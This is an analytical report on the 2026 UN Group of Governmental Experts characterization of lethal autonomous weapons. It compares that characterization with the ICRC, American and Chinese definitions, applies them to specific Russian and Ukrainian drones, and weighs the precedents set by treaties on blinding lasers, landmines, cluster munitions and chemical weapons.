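The GGE characterizes LAWS in paragraph 25 of the report it adopted on 4 September. Sari (2026), a University of Exeter working paper, gives a slightly earlier version, in which a LAWS combines weapons with technology able to "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operating the system". Delegates had argued over several of these words for years, and they had still not settled the paragraph when the chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated his revised draft on 3 September.

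The definition in the chair's September 2025 draft mentioned only selecting and engaging a target, and a few delegations wanted "identify" restored. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that some of them meant recognizing an object that matches a target profile, the stored description of what to attack, while others meant creating the profile. On the second reading, a drone whose programmers had supplied pictures of a howitzer would fall outside the definition, because it had not worked out for itself what one looks like. The December 2025 draft restored "identify", and its final paragraph states that a system still counts if a person has programmed the set of potential targets or their characteristics.

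Negotiators took longer to agree on the word "lethal." China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep it because it is in the group's mandate. Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others replied that humanitarian law does not classify weapons by whether they kill. The compromise kept "lethal" but added that a system still counts if its users only injure people or damage objects with it.

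Early in the final week, In den Bosch also added "with lethal force" to the opening sentence, telling delegates he needed it for consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would now fall outside the definition. In den Bosch answered that the sentence on injury and damage prevented that.

China then asked for much more. Its delegate proposed limiting the characterization to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". He gave the example of a device that marks targets or lights up a battlefield and might kill someone by accident. His concern was fair, but the wording would also have excluded weapons designed primarily to destroy equipment, such as a drone built to hunt howitzers. Russia could therefore have said that the V2U was outside the definition even if it chose every target itself.

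In den Bosch rejected the idea because armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose. He gave the example of the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. According to the United Nations transcript, he stated for the record just before the report was adopted that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterization, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters.

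Under the other important sentence, a system is not a LAWS when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or "specific group of targets", that it will engage. Bangladesh and Panama, among others, preferred "group of specific targets", because a "specific group" might be only a category. In den Bosch recorded that "specific group of targets" means a grouping the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. Drones that an officer sends against a battery a scout has just filmed are therefore outside the characterization, but drones he sends to attack any howitzer in a wood are inside it.

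He had also tried adding the "moment of engagement" to this sentence, to deal with weapons that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets. Britain and Singapore objected that soldiers cannot fix the exact moment of impact for ordinary missiles or torpedoes either. Taken literally, the addition would have classed a Lancet with a marked target as a LAWS. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. The chair mentioned neither phrase in his explanation on 4 September, so neither may have survived.

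The result is a working characterization that states can still modify. Türkiye called the characterization descriptive when joining the consensus. Russia and China also accepted it, and they gave up little by doing so because nothing in the elements forbids a weapon merely for being a LAWS.

### The ICRC, American and Chinese definitions

The ICRC's May 2021 position describes autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person activates the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors pick up something that fits its target profile. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) lists heat, movement, shape and speed as features the sensors may detect. The ICRC's definition does not mention identification or lethality, and it does not require AI.

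In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC calls the July draft characterization "workable and principled" and urges states not to narrow it. It did not press its own wording on the group.

The American definition, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It explicitly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. The directive separates these from semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This second category resembles the GGE's exclusion but is based on what the weapon is intended to do. A drone that can pick its own targets, issued to soldiers with orders to use only its target lock, could therefore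 be semi-autonomous under the directive and still have the capability that the GGE describes.

China's 2018 paper lists five basic characteristics of LAWS:

- a payload large enough to kill;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to stop the device once it has started;
- killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- learning from its environment in ways that exceed human expectations.

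China's 2022 paper gives the same five conditions for "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. "Acceptable" ones may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time and use them lawfully. The paper introduces the list with "include but not be limited to", which leaves a little doubt about how the conditions combine, but it most naturally means that a weapon must meet all of them. An army has no reason to build a weapon that could attack its own soldiers and that nobody could call back, so a ban on this class would be easy to sign but would restrain almost nobody.

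### Six systems under four definitions

The table applies the definitions to the kinds of system described in earlier sections. The swarm in the table is hypothetical, because public evidence does not show who picks the targets in Chinese swarms. In this hypothetical swarm, the drones choose what to attack while an operator watches and can call them off.

| System | GGE | ICRC | United States | China's "unacceptable" class |
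|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet with target lock | Outside | Outside | Outside (semi-autonomous) | Outside |
| Geran with AI module | Depends on who picks the target | Depends on who picks the target | Depends on who picks the target | Outside |
| V2U without a modem, as CSIS describes it | Covered | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| Molniya with Jetson computer | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Outside |
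| Supervised swarm | Covered | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| Decision-support software | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The Lancet is the easy case. Its crew picks the howitzer, so the software has nothing left to select, however well it steers.

Whether the three broader definitions cover the Geran depends on whether the drone itself "selects" its target, because the AI module is the same in each case. If planners stored the position of a bridge and the drone finds it by matching terrain images, they chose the target and the software only navigates. If someone steers the drone through the radio link, a person intervenes. But if it searches a district for anything that resembles a vehicle, as the military analyst Oleg Katkov claims it does, all three definitions cover it.

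CSIS describes a V2U that finds vehicles and people by itself and has no link to an operator. A drone like that meets the GGE's wording, and it operates "without intervention" because nobody could intervene. It also meets China's condition that no one can stop it, at least once it is in the air. It does not meet China's learning condition, because no published evidence shows a V2U changing its own software in flight. It is arguable whether it kills "regardless of targets", since a drone trained on howitzers and lorries does discriminate between targets, though perhaps badly.

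The GGE's characterization is harder to apply than the table suggests, because it combines a test of what a weapon can do with an exclusion that depends on the particular attack. If CSIS is right, a V2U can choose a target on every flight. Yet when a crew loads the coordinates of one building in Kharkiv, people have determined the specific target, and the exclusion seems to apply. The same drone could therefore be a LAWS in one attack and not in another. In den Bosch told delegates to read the two sentences together and consistently, which is sensible but does not settle how to classify the drone.

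The experimental Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia raises a similar problem. Soldiers apparently sent it to a petrol station, where its software picked a propane tank. If the tank was the target, the software chose it, but if the station was the target, Russia could argue that people chose it and the software found the best place to hit, much as a Lancet is said to aim for a vehicle's weak points. It is more convincing to treat the tank as the target because, according to the investigators, the code listed types of object to attack, though Russia could still dispute this reading.

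The question with the swarm is whether supervision counts as intervention. An operator who watches 96 drones and does nothing has not intervened in the choice of any target. The American directive covers the swarm because it explicitly includes supervised systems, and the GGE's text covers it because the drones are capable of attacking without intervention. China's definition leaves it out of the unacceptable class because the operator can stop it, even if he never does and could not follow what 96 drones were doing.

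Decision-support software falls outside all four definitions because it does not attack anything. Australia's delegate said the GGE's text was not meant to capture software that merely passes information to a LAWS. That changes if an army connects the software to a launcher that fires at each recommended target without human approval. The two would then be components that "operate together", the phrase the chair put in place of "functionally integrated". The software remains outside the definitions as long as an officer approves each strike, even if the approval takes only a second or two.

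Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls the scope of the talks "very narrow" for this reason. He told AFP, in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, that Americans engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in this year's war against Iran. At that rate, the officers who approve the targets may matter more than the definition of the weapon. That is a good argument for separate rules on decision support, but widening the definition of LAWS to include it would blur the one distinction that delegations have managed to draw.

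### Which came first

In both claims about weapons outpacing diplomacy, a weapon is "in service" once it has been issued to operational units. One claim concerns agreement on a characterization, which states reached on 4 September 2026. The other concerns agreement on limits, which cannot come before the GGE recommends an instrument and its legal form. The GGE is due to do that by the end of 2028.

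If the definitions cover any weapon that selects its own targets, with or without AI, the weapons came first by decades. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told AFP that even an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in that sense. The American directive excludes mines but covers the automatic guns that have defended warships since about 1980. Czechia asked the GGE not to capture such defences by accident, and the December draft allowed for excluding certain types of system later.

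In the 1990s Israel sold China the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radar signals and dives on their source without anyone's approval. The Harpy is not AI-enabled, but it fits the GGE's wording unless its crew has picked out a particular radar. China therefore probably had a covered weapon well before the Geneva talks began in 2014.

These old weapons make the claim true but not very interesting. The useful comparison is of AI-enabled weapons. For these, the GGE, ICRC and American definitions give the same dates because each depends on who selects the target.

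| Evidence of a covered AI-enabled weapon | Date | Lead over 4 September 2026 | Lead over the end of 2028 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2Us attack Velykyi Burluk | 24 May 2025 | 15 months | Just over 3½ years | An operator may have picked the targets |
| First confirmed use of the camera-equipped Shahed MS001 | 19 June 2025 | 14 months | 3½ years | A radio link was on board |
| Captured V2Us without a modem | September 2025 | About a year | Just over 3 years | The crew may have loaded fixed coordinates |
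| Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia | 6 July 2026 | 2 months | 2½ years | Whether the station or the tank was the target |

The evidence is stronger for the later dates. September 2025 is the best single estimate for the V2U, because the lack of a receiver at least means that no pilot was flying the drone. If recovered code is also required, the first case is the Molniya, and the lead over the characterization shrinks to two months, or about four counting from the start of Russia's reported tests in May 2026. The lead is therefore between two and fifteen months.

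Some observers would say that no fielded weapon meets the proposed definitions. In November 2026, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza, and that some experts thought weapons that choose and kill by themselves were months away. The same week, AFP cited analysts who said Russia had already deployed autonomous weapons. WGCU's description fits the great majority of drones at the front, but the Zaporizhzhia code is specific evidence that it does not fit all of them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) more cautiously notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

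Using a weapon is also weaker evidence of fielding than issuing it to units. Russia may have flown the Zaporizhzhia drones as an experiment. The public evidence that it fielded this type of drone, a report that a named brigade uses such Molniyas, came only in December 2026, about three months after the characterization. The V2U was more likely in service earlier, because Beskrestnov estimated that dozens were launched a day, which would be hard to do without regular crews.

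The date of the agreement is uncertain too. States were already drafting when the V2U appeared. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions of the rolling text from 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, the latter twelve days before the Velykyi Burluk attack. The version of 18 December 2025 recorded provisional consensus on a characterization very close to the final one. If that counts as the agreement and only the Molniya is accepted as proof, the definition came first by five to seven months. The fielding and the agreement are close enough in time to allow this reading, but it is strained because the December text also warned that nothing was final, and the most contested words changed afterwards.

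New evidence could move the weapon's date earlier. In August 2026, the press first described code from drones that Russia had apparently been testing since May, and Ukrainian engineers may have files from older V2Us. China has no comparable date, because no published evidence shows a PLA unit with an AI-enabled weapon that selects its own targets. On that narrower test, the characterization came first, as far as outsiders can tell.

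China's own definition reverses the order, because no known Russian or Chinese weapon meets all five of its conditions. If that remains true, a protocol signed in 2028 or even 2040 would still precede any weapon it banned.

The gap before limits is larger and depends less on the choice of evidence. Even counting from July 2026, it is two and a half years to the end of 2028, which is only the deadline for the group's recommendation. A binding protocol would then need ratifications and the CCW's six-month wait, so legal limits could take effect in about mid-2029 at the earliest. If the group recommends a voluntary text, binding limits may never come.

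### Software updates and rules on use

The proposed definitions classify weapons by what they can do, and software can change that without visibly altering the weapon. The Lancet already has a camera and neural networks trained on vehicles. Its makers could plausibly write an update that lets it dive on the first howitzer it recognizes, without the crew marking a target. The airframe and warhead would stay the same, and an inspector's count of a brigade's LAWS could become wrong within a day.

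The GGE's phrase "is capable of" prevents an army from exempting a drone by declaring that it is meant for use with an operator, as it could have under China's rejected amendment. But "capable" could mean capable with the software now loaded, in which case a unit could avoid the characterization by keeping the autonomous version on a memory card until it was needed. It could also mean capable after a foreseeable update, which would cover almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent computer, and many governments would refuse to sign. In den Bosch's explanation did not settle which meaning applies.

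The December 2025 draft only partly covered updates. It asked states to review changes to "existing LAWS" that significantly affected how those systems identify, select and engage targets, but the group later dropped this provision. A Lancet with a target lock is not an existing LAWS, so an update that made it one would not have triggered that review. The update might have fallen under the separate review of new weapons, if the army regarded new software as a new weapon. The draft also mentioned "real-time machine learning" in a separate measure on mission limits, but that measure concerned changes that a system makes to itself, not updates by its makers.

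States could revise the definition as the technology changes, and Cameroon's delegate valued the paragraph that allows this. But an engineer can update a drone overnight, whereas 128 governments working by consensus took three years to agree on the present wording.

Rules on use avoid much of the problem because they apply to an attack rather than to a model of drone. A rule might require the commander to limit the area, the time and the types of target when no person has chosen the specific target. That duty would be the same whether the drone could choose targets when it left the factory or gained the ability last week. The ICRC's two main proposals work partly this way. One would ban autonomous weapons "designed or used" so that the presence of a person triggers them. The other would restrict LAWS to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carried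 soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon.

Existing law offers some support for this approach. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that an attacker must verify the particular object being targeted, not just its category. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object on the sensor is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. If that reading is right, an army still has this duty even if its drone falls outside paragraph 25. France also told delegates in the drafting debate that humanitarian law still covers whatever the characterization leaves out.

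But rules on use are harder for outsiders to check, because wreckage seldom shows what a commander ordered. A state investigating its own soldiers could find out from mission files and orders, so the rules would work best in armies that already want to obey them.

The rules on use also apply only once soldiers have the weapon. An army could buy thousands of drones that choose their own targets and would break those rules only when it launched one unlawfully. The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer would have applied earlier, but only to LAWS incapable of lawful use. Almost any drone can be used lawfully somewhere, so that paragraph would probably not have kept the V2U out of service either.

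## Earlier weapons treaties: whether limits came before or after use

A protocol on autonomous weapons in 2028 would come about three years after Ukrainians first captured V2Us without modems, which is quick by historical standards. Armies laid anti-personnel mines on a large scale for half a century before most states banned them. The first large gas attack was in 1915, but states did not agree on a treaty against using gas until 1925, or on a ban on making and storing it until 1993.

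The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* lists five treaties that each ban a whole class of weapons: biological (1972), chemical (1993), anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear (2017). Armies had used all of these weapons before the treaties. States therefore usually field a weapon before they ban it, so fielding alone does not show that talks have failed. The table sets out four cases, including blinding lasers, on which states agreed unusually early.

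| Weapon | First fielding | Agreement | Forum | Russia and China | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Early 1980s, on a few British warships; never in wide service | 1995 | CCW, by consensus | Both joined | None |
| Anti-personnel mines | Mass use from the Second World War | 1996 (restrictions); 1997 (ban) | CCW for the restrictions; separate talks led by Canada for the ban | Both accepted the restrictions and stayed out of the ban | For the ban, members' annual reports; no standing inspectorate |
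| Cluster munitions | Second World War | 2008 | Separate talks led by Norway | Both outside | Members' annual reports; no standing inspectorate |
| Chemical weapons | 1915, on a large scale | 1899 (gas shells); 1925 (use); 1993 (possession) | Hague peace conference; Geneva conference; UN-linked disarmament talks | Both joined the 1925 and 1993 treaties | None until 1997, then international inspectors |

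### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare laser attacks on people illegal. A few states interested in such weapons objected, and most others thought the idea was science fiction, as the ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish what the weapons could do. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

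By then the United States had been working on such weapons for over a decade. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) cites estimates that it had spent more than $400 million by 1995 without fully fielding any of them. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would mount on a rifle to find and jam enemy sights. It could also permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. On 31 August 1995 the US military ordered 50 of them, plus 25 low-power versions for training, as part of a programme for about 2,500.

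China's Norinco was already offering a rival, a tripod-mounted laser called the ZM-87, which it marketed at an arms fair that spring. In a leaflet, the company promised that the laser would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Soviet ships had also aimed lasers at Western aircrews in the 1980s. Human Rights Watch named China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia and Britain as countries that had allegedly done some research on blinding lasers.

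On the six-stage scale, the LCMS had reached purchase and the ZM-87 had reached demonstration. Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. Peters makes the safer claim that it came before wide deployment. British warships carried lasers to dazzle pilots in the early 1980s, and the Federation of American Scientists records an unconfirmed claim that Soviet-built lasers blinded Chinese soldiers during the war between China and Vietnam.

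Russia was an early supporter of a ban on blinding lasers. Only thirteen countries spoke at an expert meeting in August 1994, and Russia was one of the twelve in favour. By January 1995 supporters numbered 25, and the United States was the only delegation to oppose a protocol. Then Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September, a day after the LCMS order, Perry announced that his department would prohibit lasers designed to blind permanently. It cancelled the LCMS on 5 October.

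Before the CCW's first Review Conference opened in Vienna that September, China had said only that delegates should concentrate on landmines. On the second day, its delegate announced that he was ready to negotiate. He later criticized a German draft as too weak because it would not have covered a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative. Doswald-Beck does not explain why China agreed, but she thinks the ZM-87 leaflet helped the campaign by convincing indifferent governments that the weapons were real and would spread.

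States gave up rather little. The protocol forbids using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is a weapon's only combat purpose or one of several. Rangefinders, target designators and lasers that disable optical equipment stayed legal. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that a ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate verification. India strongly supported a clause on consulting each other about compliance, but negotiators ran out of time for that too.

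The phrase "specifically designed" in the laser ban came from the United States. Any battlefield laser rangefinder can blind by accident, so a ban on all lasers capable of blinding would have covered equipment that most modern armies relied on. Judging lasers by purpose made the ban easy to accept, but it also meant the ban prohibited little. In 2026 China proposed a similar test of purpose for LAWS, but the GGE's chair rejected it and chose a test based on what a weapon "is capable of".

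The ban's narrow scope probably explains most of the consensus. In a memo on the laser precedent, Stop Killer Robots (2014) argues that this reassured the major military powers, and notes that states expected to oppose the ban stayed silent. Timing also helped, because no army had to take blinding lasers away from its units, and the Pentagon had lost only development money and a five-week-old order. The conference was mainly about mines. Delegates settled the laser text in four half-day sessions, and a few states worked out the hardest wording in private.

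Doswald-Beck worked for the ICRC and Peters was a consultant to Human Rights Watch, so both had reason to credit the campaign. The dates support their account for the United States, which reversed its position within months after the report and the letters. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, in Laser Focus World, reports that a general at the US Army's infantry school was still urging laser development in 1994, so American officers had not lost interest on their own.

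The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, and a UN treaty record on vLex lists 109 parties. In November 1995, a US Army legal memorandum had argued that the protocol prohibited only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals, but Perry rejected this reading the following May. Meanwhile, Norinco appeared to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale.

Nobody has documented widespread use of blinding lasers in any war since then, though armies do use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which the protocol allows. The ban may have caused that restraint, but the weapon was also not very attractive to armies. Each LCMS would have cost between $85,000 and $100,000, and it needed a clear line of sight to its target, in which case an infantryman could use a rifle instead.

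### Mines and cluster munitions

The Vienna conference that agreed on lasers failed to reach agreement on mines. CCW states finished an amended mines protocol on 3 May 1996, according to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site. The protocol restricts how armies may use mines but does not ban them. Russia and China both accepted it and used an option to postpone some of its technical requirements for up to nine years.

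Governments that wanted a complete ban then negotiated one without the others. Canada led the talks, and a large group of states adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997, less than seventeen months after the CCW text. The treaty forbids the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons too (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

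The mine ban has had large effects on the states that joined. By late 2025, 94 of them had together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Human Rights Watch (2024) also credits the treaty with a drop in production and a virtual end to international transfers. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, but the 2025 Monitor listed only 12 that still developed, produced or acquired them or had not promised to stop.

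Russia and China are both among the 12. Russia appeared to be producing mines and has used them extensively in Ukraine since February 2022. China is not known to be producing them now, but is on the list because it has never committed to stop permanently. The stigma that the treaty attached to mines may have influenced China, but so may the lack of a land war in the past three decades that would have used up its stocks.

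Casualty figures are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 10 per cent. The total includes people hurt by unexploded shells, which the treaty does not cover. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, account for half of the total, according to country figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Many of the victims in Syria were returning home after the war to land that was still contaminated.

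The withdrawals are more serious evidence against it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each exit took effect six months later, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries are on or near Russia's borders and cited the threat from Russia. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the number that members had destroyed since the treaty began, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028.

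Ukraine has stayed in the treaty but claims to have suspended it until the war ends, which the treaty does not permit. The National reports that Ukraine has been making and using mines, including 3D-printed ones and others dropped from drones. Lebanon has joined the treaty, which now has 162 members.

The United States also stayed out of the ban, but it stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and kept to that policy for more than thirty years. In late 2024 it announced two transfers of the mines to Ukraine. A state can evidently observe part of a ban without joining it, but it may stop when a war makes the weapon useful again.

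Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Explosives that fail to go off can kill people decades later, as they still do in Laos. After the CCW failed to agree on a ban, Norway led separate talks, and in May 2008 more than a hundred states adopted a convention that bans using, making, storing or transferring cluster munitions. Russia and China did not take part.

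Members have complied better with the cluster munitions convention than with the mine treaty. No member is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred cluster munitions since joining, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Members have destroyed 1.49 million of the weapons, which held 179 million smaller explosives. UN News (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped producing cluster munitions and that all but Argentina have joined the convention.

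Little has changed outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026. There was evidence of new production in nine countries, including Russia and China. Russia used North Korean cluster munitions in attacks on Ukraine, so transfers have also continued. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, the first member to do so.

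Comparing members with non-members exaggerates what the convention achieved, because states that wanted to keep the weapon did not join. The former producers are better evidence of its effect because they gave up a weapon they had made, though some may have been ready to stop anyway.

Most of these figures come from campaigners. Human Rights Watch helped found the coalition that publishes the cluster munition figures, and the mine campaign publishes its own. But both publish findings that reflect badly on the treaties, including Ukraine's violations and Greece's failure to destroy its mines by a 2008 deadline. Neither treaty has a permanent inspection body, so without the campaigners there would be little to go on besides governments' reports about themselves.

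### The claim that the CCW has made no law in thirty years

In November 2003, CCW states adopted a binding protocol on explosive remnants of war. It entered into force three years later, and Russia and China have both joined it. Some press coverage of the 2026 talks wrongly claims that the CCW has produced no new weapons law in thirty years, though the laser protocol and the amended mines protocol are both older than that.

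The 2003 protocol requires parties to clear unexploded shells and abandoned ammunition from territory they control, record what they fired, and share that information, though phrases such as "where feasible" qualify many of these duties. It does not forbid any weapon or restrict who may be attacked with one. It would be more accurate to say that the CCW has put no new limits on using a weapon since May 1996.

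CCW states tried again with cluster munitions after the 2008 ban. A draft protocol in 2011 would have prohibited those made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones for years. The United States, Russia and China were willing to work with the draft, but about fifty states rejected it, mostly because it would have given legal cover to weapons they had already banned among themselves. Because the CCW works by consensus, supporters of strict rules can also block weak ones, and they could do so in 2028 if the GGE offers a text that mainly protects existing drones.

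### Chemical weapons

States first limited gas before anyone had fired a gas shell. At The Hague in 1899 they agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or poisonous gases. Germany accepted the declaration, but on 22 April 1915 it released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium, and argued that cylinders were not projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells. Doswald-Beck therefore overlooks an early ban in the claim about 1868, perhaps because the ban failed so badly.

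The 1899 declaration is as much a precedent for limits before use as the laser protocol. But it covered only one method of delivering gas, and an army that wanted to use gas chose another. By 1915 gas seemed to offer a way out of trench warfare, an advantage that generals did not expect from blinding lasers.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but allowed states to make and store it. Many joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so in practice it was closer to a promise not to use gas first. The Soviet Union and China both joined within four years. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although both were parties. In the Second World War the European powers held large stocks but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, probably more from fear of retaliation than respect for the protocol.

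The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closed the gap by forbidding production and possession, and it created an inspection organization that began work in 1997. Russia declared the world's largest stock, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017. China also joined. This is the strongest case of limits working after fielding, since a major power gave up a weapon it held in quantity and let outside inspectors watch.

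Inspectors are much better at checking what a state declares than at finding what it hides. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a military nerve agent in Salisbury. In 2024 the organization's laboratories found tear gas, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare, in samples Ukraine collected from a trench. The United States has also accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin at the front. Russia denies the accusations.

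A tonne of nerve agent requires a factory and storage, and inspectors can count the barrels and watch workers burn them. Software that lets a drone select a howitzer as a target fits on a memory card, so inspectors using the same methods would have very little to count.

### How much the precedents can support

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, compared successful and failed attempts at arms control across history in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They conclude that success depends on how desirable and feasible a limit is. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people find it. Feasibility covers the political and social conditions that help an agreement hold. They think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably out of reach, but limits on particular uses may be possible.

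Their first criterion fits the four cases well. Blinding lasers were horrible and not very useful. Mines and cluster munitions are also widely condemned, but states that expect to defend long land borders want them. The use of gas spread when armies thought it would let them break through trench lines, and gas became easier to give up once soldiers had masks and other weapons did more damage.

Russia and China joined the treaties banning blinding lasers and chemical weapons but not those banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Whether their own forces wanted to keep a weapon explains this better than the date of its first use, since armies had used gas long before they made cluster munitions. Russia has also sought an early limit itself. In 1868 it called the conference in St Petersburg that banned small exploding bullets, after its own engineers had developed one.

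Any rule drawn from these four cases is weak. The sample is small, and people remember these cases because each ended in a treaty. A fair sample would include failed attempts, such as the medieval Church's condemnation of the crossbow, which soldiers kept using. Peters notes that some historians doubt the Church's motives there too, since peasants could use crossbows to shoot knights from a distance.

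The laser ban was early, narrow and aimed at a weapon of doubtful value, so it is unclear which of these made it succeed. The 1899 declaration was also early and narrow, but it failed against a weapon that generals came to want. One comparison cannot settle why some bans succeed, but it suggests that acting early is not enough.

Earlier treaties show that states can agree to limit a weapon already in use, and that members then destroy stockpiles. They give much less reason to expect restraint from armies whose states do not join. They also all cover weapons that a soldier or an inspector can recognize on sight, such as mines and gas shells, which is not true of LAWS.

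## What early fielding does to the chances of agreement

States have usually limited a weapon only after using it, so late rules on LAWS would not be unusual. The effect of early use on the chances of agreement is less obvious. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, jobs, factories and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

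When the Geneva meetings began in 2014, delegates could have banned AI-enabled weapons before anyone owned them, but they would have had to guess how those weapons would work. By March 2026 the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, was worried about delay, and told Le Poidevin that if states wait, "it almost gets to a stage where you're too late".

Collingridge advised governments to keep their choices easy to reverse, so that they could correct mistakes when they found them. He did not conclude that they should always act early. Drones that choose their own targets fit his dilemma only partly. An army at war uses up its attack drones within months, and an engineer can delete a function with an update, so the army is not stuck with the hardware. The training, the suppliers and the commanders' expectation that a drone will get through jamming are harder to change.

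### Why fielding first might make limits harder

One argument is that fielding a weapon gives armies and companies a stake in it. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister from January to July 2026, is an example. After losing his post, he said he would start a defence company, with the chief executive of the American software firm Palantir among its first investors. In September he announced an "Army of Robots" initiative, which aims to have a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier within six months, according to *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* in The Indian Express. His investors would lose money if a treaty banned what he builds.

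But Fedorov's career also shows vested interests working against the new weapons. Some Ukrainian commanders thought his plans for robotic warfare had little relevance to fighting in muddy trenches, according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg. Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* reports that he blamed defence-industry lobbyists for pushing to have him removed. In a New York Times interview, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, he had described contracts, apparently for tanks and artillery shells, as fat to trim. If he is right about the lobbyists, the companies with the most to lose made conventional weapons and resisted the new ones.

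A government with a stake in AI-enabled weapons may still support rules on them. Ukraine has tested drones that choose their own targets, yet The Guardian listed it in November among the states ready for a new protocol, and in September its delegates defended the review of modified weapons. Belarus voted against negotiations even though it is not a leading developer.

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) that states set standards by what their armies do as well as by what their diplomats sign. Every time an army uses a more automated weapon without much protest, less human control starts to look normal. Their main example is air defence, where crews may have only seconds to approve a shot that the system proposes.

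Ukrainian air defence is moving the same way. In June 2026 Fedorov announced that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Shahed in the Kharkiv region with software handling 95 per cent of the engagement, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The operator still made the decision to fire, so the percentage alone means little. Another Ukrainian system, ALITA, will have 64 interceptors and a crew of two, RBC-Ukraine reports. An operator would still give the final command, but the interceptors fly at up to 450 kilometres an hour, which leaves little time to decide.

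This matters for LAWS only if habits formed in shooting down drones carry over to attacks on people. A Shahed has no one on board, so a hasty decision to fire wastes at most an interceptor, unless the interceptor hits an airliner. But ALITA's developers also want it to shoot down helicopters, which have crews.

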